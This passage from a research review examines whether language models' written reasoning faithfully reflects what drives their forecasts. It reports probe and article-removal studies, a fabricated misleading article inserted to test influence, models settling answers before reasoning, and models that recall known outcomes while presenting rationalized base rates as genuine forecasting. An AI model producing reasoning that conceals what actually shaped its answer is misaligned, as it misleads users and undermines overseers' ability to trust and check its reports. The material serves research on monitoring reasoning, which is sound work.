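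On the MMLU exam, forced answers and probes often predicted the final answer from the beginning, long before the reader could. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 had an internal confidence of over 90% from the start, but it still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On the harder science questions in GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved together, so the written reasoning seems to have helped the model reach its answer.

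Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The two exams differed much less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so a model's text can lag behind its internal state even on hard questions.

By this standard, Eternis-Forecaster treats forecasts like easy exam questions, but it gets only about a third of them right. A model can settle on an exam answer early because it has already learned the answer, but it may settle on a forecast early because it has read all the material it will get and more reasoning can't reveal what will happen. The 8B model got 86% to 94% of questions right when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% when they didn't. Some of that gap must exist because journalists write more about likely outcomes, which are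 easier to predict, but the whole gap is many times larger than the gain from reasoning.

The result may not apply to systems that decide what to look up as they reason. Eternis-Forecaster received its articles before it started, whereas the system that forecast Frontier's bankruptcy did its own searches. Emptying the reasoning of a system that searches as it reasons would also remove the searches, and the forced answer could be much worse. The lower match on questions with few or no articles is weak evidence that the supplied news matters, although those questions also came from a later period.

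Even a decision to search may come before the reasoning, though. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a probe could predict whether a reasoning model would use a tool, sometimes before the model had written anything. When they pushed the model's internal state towards the opposite decision, its behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision. These flips are stronger evidence than the probe's predictions alone, because a probe may detect information that plays no part in the model's choice.

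### Removing news articles

Altering the evidence can help show what determines the forecast, which the forced-answer test leaves open. Sarfati and colleagues had Eternis-Forecaster 8B repeat its forecasts on 354 questions with one article removed at a time, for a total of 1,303 removals. For each removal, they compared the average stated probability over three runs with the average over three runs on the full prompt. They also compared the wording of the reasoning, allowing for how much it varies between runs on the same prompt.

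The removal moved the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Across all removals, the rank correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning text was only 0.22.

This seems to show that an article can influence a forecast without leaving a trace in the reasoning, but many of the 460 shifts could themselves be chance. If single forecasts have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the difference between two averages of three has a standard deviation of

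$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.82\,\sigma .$$

With $\sigma$ at 6.5 percentage points, about 35% of the differences would exceed five points even if the articles had no effect, which is the share Sarfati and colleagues found. They planned to compare the shifts with ordinary variation between runs but report no result. The forecasters built by Alur and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues varied by about 7 and 10 points between runs, although both did new searches each time. If much of the movement in the 8B model's forecasts was also chance, there was often no reason for the text to change.

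The measure of text is also crude. It counts overlapping words and characters, so changing "likely" to "unlikely" barely registers, while rewording the same argument counts as a large change. The measure of the forecast tracks only the stated probability, so if removing an article switches the answer from India to China but leaves the confidence at 40%, the forecast counts as unchanged. The 23% is therefore rough and could be too high or too low.

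### Inserting a false article

The written reasoning looks much better when the researchers add evidence. For 489 questions, they had a Claude model write one misleading article and put it among the real ones. They then used Claude to judge whether the forecaster's reasoning mentioned the misleading article.

| | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Swayed by the article and mentioned it | 81.2% |
| Mentioned it but resisted it | 14.7% |
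| Swayed by it without mentioning it | 2.5% |
| Neither | 1.6% |

The article counted as mentioned for a question if any of three runs mentioned it, which slightly overstates how often the model did so. Of the 1,227 individual runs in which the article swayed the forecast, 46 did not mention it, still under 4%.

The reasoning mentioned the false article, but the forecasts were poor because the model accepted almost any plausible story. A reader could at least have spotted the source and checked it. The reasoning can mention a false article and still not show that another is missing, because a striking new article is easy to mention but a model can't mention one it has never seen. A reader could detect the removal only by comparing the reasoning written with and without the article, and most users see only one version.

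### Reading confidence from the model's internal state

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes to predict from the 8B model's internal state whether its answer would be right. The best probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time.

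The probe and the stated confidence were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both. A formula fitted to past forecasts might therefore give the stated confidence an advantage similar to the probe's. The probe was trained on thousands of questions with known outcomes, while the researchers left the stated confidence uncorrected. In a separate mathematics test, using a model trained to be well calibrated, they did rescale the stated confidence, and its calibration error was 0.125, lower than the probe's 0.143.

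Probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had started reasoning. Written reasoning seems to have added almost nothing to the model's ability to distinguish forecasts that would be right from those that would be wrong. Reasoning did improve that ability in Yoon and colleagues' trivia test.

Probes did more for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. Calibration error fell from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air, and AUROC rose by about 0.1 for both. Some of the reasoning contained a draft answer or probability that the probe could have picked up. With those runs excluded, AUROC was still clearly higher for GLM-4.5-Air, by 0.11, but the gain for GLM-4.7-Flash could have been due to chance. GLM-4.5-Air apparently encoded information about its own accuracy that was missing from its stated confidence,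 so rescaling that confidence could not have recovered it.

The researchers call a similar probe a lie detector. When they removed or inserted articles, the probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning had not visibly changed. The rank correlation between the sizes of the two shifts was 0.57, compared with 0.22 for the text. But the comparison is biased towards the probe, because only the 0.57 includes the false articles, which moved forecasts openly and often. The agreement could also be due to chance, since a random difference between runs could move both the forecast and the probe's reading. And because the method needs a second run with altered evidence, a user can't check a single forecast for hidden influences with it.

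### Whether the tests measure faithfulness

Sarfati and colleagues adapted their evidence tests from a 2026 paper by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, who argue that faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness. Other critics have found that the metrics often give different results. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which this happened on the same data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that measures based on changing the text and measures based on changing the model are related but not interchangeable.

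Tests that remove the reasoning can also mislead. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models, one known to be more faithful, and found that such a test ranked them in the wrong order, because removing the reasoning changed the more faithful model's answers less. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues found that probes got better at predicting the final answer as the reasoning went on, but forced answers did not, perhaps because the models had never learned to answer partway through their reasoning. A forced answer can therefore differ from the final answer even when the model has already settled on the final one.

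Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the text false. In their main experiments, the hint test labelled at least 80% of texts unfaithful. When they replaced those texts with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model and hint, so some of the texts labelled unfaithful had affected the answer.

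Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each answer many times. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, the chance that at least one of 16 texts from a small Google model mentioned it was close to 90%. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its texts would reach the same figure. When the model that checked the texts for mentions of the hint reported one, it was right only 36% of the time, although the results held when they kept only texts without any of the hint's words.

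Forecasts give some support to the idea that a model's written reasoning is incomplete. In Reber and colleagues' basketball test, comparing two forecasts of the same game revealed about four factual questions on which they disagreed, and comparing nine revealed 28. Forecasts that picked the same winner could still disagree on these questions. The reasoning written for one forecast therefore includes only a small sample of the considerations a model might raise, and it may be hard to tell which of them affected the number the model gave.

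Zaman and Srivastava's most useful contribution is a way to measure how much of an influence passes through the text. Let $x$ be the prompt without a hint and $c$ the reasoning written from it, let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the same with the hint, and let $p$ be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) ,$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c) .$$

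The direct effect is how much the answer changes when the hint is added but the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is how much it changes when the old prompt is kept but the reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote under the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint changed the models' written reasoning, which in turn changed their answers, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

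The same method would work for a news article in a forecasting prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives Frontier a 10% chance of filing without the article on its rival, 11% with the article but with reasoning written before seeing it, and 18% without the article but with reasoning written after reading it. Most of the article's influence would have passed through the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning mentioned the article. If the last two figures were swapped, most of the influence would have bypassed the reasoning. Researchers would first have to cut any stated probability from the end of the reasoning, since the model could copy it. They would also need enough runs to tell an eight-point shift from chance, and three per prompt would rarely be enough.

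## Reasoning that claims more than the evidence supports

A forecast can follow from its written steps and still be poorly supported, because the steps may lack evidence. Most unsupported steps are harder to spot than those in the Frontier Airlines run, where the model applied Bayes' rule correctly to factors that included the outcome it was forecasting.

### Unsupported steps in published forecasts

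Cao and colleagues published four systems' reports on whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. The shares had closed at $297.84 the day before and did not close above $300 on the 19th. The systems gave probabilities of 75%, 45%, 43% and 19%. The 19% came from Cao and colleagues' own system, AuditForecast. They also chose the example, so it illustrates the errors but doesn't show how common they are.

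The 45% came from OpenAI's o3-deep-research, which invented a base rate. Its answer gave the required price rise as about 0.7% and assumed a standard deviation of about 1% for daily moves. If moves follow a normal distribution, those figures give a 24% chance. The system first put the chance at 30–40%, then wrote that the baseline for such a threshold "might be near 0.5", and finally lowered the 50% to 45%. It gave no grounds for the 50%, which is about twice what its own assumptions imply.

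The 75% came from o4-mini-deep-research, which counted one price rise several times. Its report cited a strong run in recent weeks, a price above its moving averages, a series of higher highs since March, a momentum index in "overbought" territory, and a record high. All five are calculated from the same past prices, so someone who knows the price history learns almost nothing from the last four.

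In three of the four reports, the systems also attributed the price's repeated falls to "resistance" at $300, because the shares had traded above that level on four recent days but closed above it on only one. AuditForecast multiplied the odds by 0.78 for this reason, which lowered its forecast from 23% to 19%. But a price that moves at random and starts the day just below $300 closes above that level on only about half the days when it touches it. It would close above $300 on one or none of four such days about 31% of the time, so the pattern is weak evidence of resistance, though the explanation may be true.

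Numbers that look like data can also be guesses. In another report, AuditForecast estimated whether the singer Olivia Dean would get more than 206 million streams in a week. It took a Spotify figure of about 149 million a week and multiplied it by 1.45 to 1.55 to allow for other services, but the report gives no source for that ratio. Any ratio above 1.38 would put her over the threshold, so the stated range implies near certainty, yet the system gave a base probability of 72%. Getting 72% from a normal distribution centred on 1.5 requires a standard deviation of about 0.2, which is far wider than the range in the report. With the same standard deviation and a centre of 1.35, the probability would have been 43%. Dean did pass 206 million, so the forecast scored well anyway.

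A baseball forecast depended on two unsupported guesses. AuditForecast put Seattle's chance of beating St. Louis at 47% before considering the venue and the pitchers. The formula it cites gives 34% for the two teams' records, and the system raised this by pulling both records towards the average. That is sensible early in a season, but the report doesn't include the size of the adjustment or the reason for it. The system then multiplied the odds by 0.90 because Seattle was playing away, and by 1.60 because Seattle had the better starting pitcher. The pitchers' statistics are real, but nothing in the report shows that they justify a multiplier of 1.60. That multiplier raised the forecast for the game, which Seattle won, from 44% to 56%.

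### Correct arithmetic on a guessed ratio

Bayes' rule makes it easy to see how much can depend on a guess. In terms of odds, which are $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$, the rule is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio} .$$

The Bayes factor in the Frontier run is also called the likelihood ratio. If a company has a 10% chance of filing for bankruptcy (odds of 1 to 9) and its finance director then resigns, a forecaster has to judge how much more likely such a resignation is at a company about to file than at one that isn't.

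| Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 8 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4, counted twice | 16 to 9 | 64% |

The arithmetic in every line is correct, but few people could say from memory whether the ratio is nearer 2 or 8, and that choice changes the forecast by 29 percentage points. Counting the same resignation twice, perhaps once as "management turnover" and once as "loss of investor confidence", raises the forecast from 31% to 64%.

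An error in the probability worsens the expected Brier score by the square of that error. If the right ratio is 2, using 4 worsens the score by 0.016 and using 8 worsens it by 0.083. If the right ratio is 4, counting it twice worsens the score by 0.11.

This could explain why the Bayesian prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* worsened forecasts by about 0.025. An error of 16 percentage points is enough to produce that effect, and mistaking a ratio of 2 for 4 gives an error of 13 points. The models had no news to read, so they drew both the starting probability and the new information from the same memory, which makes double counting likely. Guesses that are too high on some questions and about right on others would also make the forecasts less accurate at ranking which events are more likely. That fits the earlier finding that boldness alone accounts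 for at most half of the worsening.

Guessed ratios are still only a possible explanation, because the published results cover the final forecasts, not the ratios behind them. Researchers could test it by extracting the starting probability and every update from the models' replies. If guessed ratios made the forecasts worse, the starting probabilities should score better than the final ones, and the loss should grow with the number of updates. Merging updates that rest on the same fact should recover some of the loss. If recalculating the final number from the model's own ratios removes most of the loss, the cause was bad arithmetic instead.

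AuditForecast's updates improved its base probabilities on all three question sets and with all three models, so Bayes' rule isn't itself the problem. The model that reviewed AuditForecast's share-price multipliers rated 66% of them about the right size, though access to the outcome may have made its ratings too generous or too harsh. On 37 events, removing the check for overlapping factors worsened the Brier score from 0.076 to 0.082, which is weak support for the double-counting explanation.

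Designers of other systems guard against the same error. Chen and colleagues, who built LEAP, don't let the model call that sets the starting probability read the evidence, because the formula would then count that evidence twice. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that removes its current probability from the evidence summary before a model judges the next item, so that the old forecast can't affect the new ratio.

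### Several reports from one source

Measuring double counting requires cases where the right answer is known exactly. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built 2,976 of them in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In each case, a hidden fact is either true or false, and two sources each issue three reports about it. Every report has a 65% chance of being right. Reports from the same source may be independent, partly dependent or copies, and the prompt states which, so a program can calculate the correct probability.

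Three reports that agree should count as three if they are independent and as one if they are copies. At the two intermediate levels of dependence that Shao and colleagues tested, they should count as 1.70 and 1.27 reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted them almost exactly right at both levels. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted them as 2.64 and 2.18, and it counted three copies as 2.9 reports. Starting from even odds, overcounting the copies this much gives a probability of 86% when it should be 65%.

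The two accurate models ran with some reasoning, and Haiku ran with its thinking disabled. Working in steps may have helped with the calculation here too, but the models also differ in other ways. A fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, also ran without reasoning and made the opposite mistake, giving three agreeing reports less weight than one.

The obvious remedy, telling models to use only the first report from each source, can make their scores worse. In tests by Shao and colleagues, this instruction improved Haiku's expected Brier score by 0.030 when the reports were copies and worsened it by 0.030 when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their scores worsened by 0.044 with independent reports because they discarded good evidence.

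Forecasters seldom know which reports share a source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. It also tested whether models treat copies as confirmation, using false claims about invented people. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims as true when given one report and 90% when given three identical reprints. Adding a note that all three reprints came from one wire story did not significantly change phi4's answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% with one report and 76% with three reprints, a difference that could be due to chance. When the note was added, it accepted none.

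Even the better model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings, and it still accepted 36% when a note identified them as rewrites of one story. Because the people were invented, the models had no other evidence, so the effect on a real forecast is probably smaller. But a system that searches for each sub-question separately has more chances to find the same wire story in different words. A general warning may not help much either. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a fake article changed systems' forecasts even though the prompt included a warning that evidence might be unreliable.

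### Scoring the forecast and its reasoning separately

A forecast can be right for bad reasons, as with Olivia Dean's streams, or wrong despite good ones. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) tried to score forecasts separately from the reasoning behind them. Their benchmark has 345 questions whose outcomes are already known. For each question, a model forecasts as if on an earlier date, usually halfway through the period the question covers, and can search only articles published before that date. It gives an answer, a probability and its sources. In some settings it also draws a causal graph, a diagram of the events it expects to lead to the outcome.

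After the outcome is known, a second system writes its own account of what happened and picks the five most important events. The benchmark then measures the model's accuracy and Brier score, the share of its sources that also appear in the later account, and the share of the five key events that appear in its graph.

Chi and colleagues tested six models on 120 of the questions, leaving out any that had opened before a model's training data ended. That left 525 forecasts in each setting. When the models could search and draw a graph, their right and wrong forecasts differed less than one might hope:

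| | Right forecasts (338) | Wrong forecasts (187) |
|---|---|---|
| Sources that appear in the later account | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Key events found | 10.8% | 8.0% |

Chi and colleagues don't report how often a right forecast had bad reasoning, but the averages limit the possible range. Right forecasts found an average of 10.8% of the five events, or 0.54 each, so at least 46% of them found none. By the same argument, between 8% and 40% of the wrong forecasts found at least one. With search but no graph, the sources hardly differed, at 63.7% for right forecasts and 61.5% for wrong ones.

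Missing a key event is not always a sign of bad reasoning, though. Some of those events happened after the date of the forecast, and the matching is strict about wording and dates. Looser matching raised the overall share of events found from 9.8% to 14.2%. The later accounts also contain mistakes. People who checked 492 events from the later accounts accepted 68% and rejected 23% for factual errors. The scores therefore measure agreement with imperfect accounts written in hindsight, so they are only a rough guide to whether the reasoning was valid.

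Access to evidence made much more difference than the graph did. The Brier scores here are averages of the six models' scores, weighted by the number of questions.

| What the model could do | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Use its own knowledge | 58.7% | 0.243 |
| Use its own knowledge and draw a graph | 56.6% | 0.252 |
| Search | 68.8% | 0.205 |
| Search and draw a graph | 64.4% | 0.223 |
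| Search and draw a graph, one day before the outcome | 74.7% | 0.188 |

Search raised accuracy by ten points. Adding a graph lowered accuracy by two points without search and by four points with search. These drops could be chance, because the six models answered many of the same questions. The graph made the reasoning more detailed and easier to check, but there was no sign that it improved the probabilities.

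A model can also answer correctly because it remembers the outcome, not because its reasoning was sound. Without search, GPT-5.4 got 69% of all 120 questions right, but only 53% of the 55 that opened after its training data ended. That implies about 83% on the 65 that opened earlier. Some of the gap may come from better knowledge of the earlier period, as Zhang and Stadie showed for other models, but some is probably recall.

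It is hard to tell from a model's reasoning whether it is recalling an outcome or forecasting it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) audited the reasoning of models that had to forecast events as if the outcomes were unknown. On a question about Russia and Ukraine from before their training cutoff, the models cited historical base rates and were always right and very confident. Their reasoning about events after the cutoff looked just as rigorous. The base rates were probably a justification for an answer the models already had, so a reader persuaded by the argument would have been misled about how well the models forecast.

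An audit of numerical forecasts gives more favourable evidence about written reasoning. In *TFRBench*, Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026) had a model grade the reasoning behind forecasts of series such as electricity use and share prices. Forecasts with better-graded reasoning tended to have smaller errors, although this may be because stronger models do better at both. Ahamed and colleagues also describe a "narrative bias", in which models write fluent reasoning that contradicts itself, and found that it did the most harm in finance.

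Giving models the benchmark's own reference reasoning reportedly raised average forecasting accuracy from about 40% to 57%. This is weak evidence that reasoning improves forecasts in general, because the reference reasoning was selected with knowledge of the outcome, which naturally makes it helpful for predicting that outcome. For each reference, the system wrote several versions, compared the resulting forecasts with what had happened, and kept the best one.

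### What explanations do to readers

People who rely on a forecast see the explanation along with the number. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model was to have answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions correctly. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

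Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. People's estimates moved closer to that confidence, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This fix is promising, but it depends on a good measure of confidence. If a forecaster is overconfident, wording that matches its confidence will pass the error on to the reader.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two datasets and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well calibrated people were. This seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' result, but that result concerns the length of explanations, and the newer study varied their style. The newer study also counted people as well calibrated if they were more accurate when more confident, which is closer to what forecasters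 call discrimination. That measure would not change if an explanation made everyone ten points more confident in every answer.

Written steps give readers something to check, which a bare 45% does not. Anyone with a table of the normal distribution can find that the 30–40% in o3-deep-research's report should have been 24%. Cao and colleagues could count overstated multipliers only because AuditForecast had written them down. This is an advantage even if the steps don't improve the forecast.

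A model's explanation doesn't reliably help readers recognise when their own judgement is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with the help of retrieved passages, a model's explanation, or both. When they judged wrongly, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were somewhat less confident with explanations than with retrieved passages, but this was true of their correct judgements as well as their wrong ones, so the explanations made them more cautious in general, not better at spotting mistakes.

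Taking longer didn't help either. The correlation between time and accuracy was only 0.10 across all conditions, and −0.54 among people who saw just an explanation. People may have spent longer on the harder claims, so the negative correlation isn't proof that reading the explanation did harm. The defence of written steps depends on people correcting a probability forecast after reading its steps, and none of these studies tested that.

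Some errors are also much easier to correct than others. A reader can redo a sum or notice that two factors describe the same price rise. In the streaming forecast, a reader can see that the ratio of 1.45 to 1.55 has no source, but needs the streaming data to correct it.
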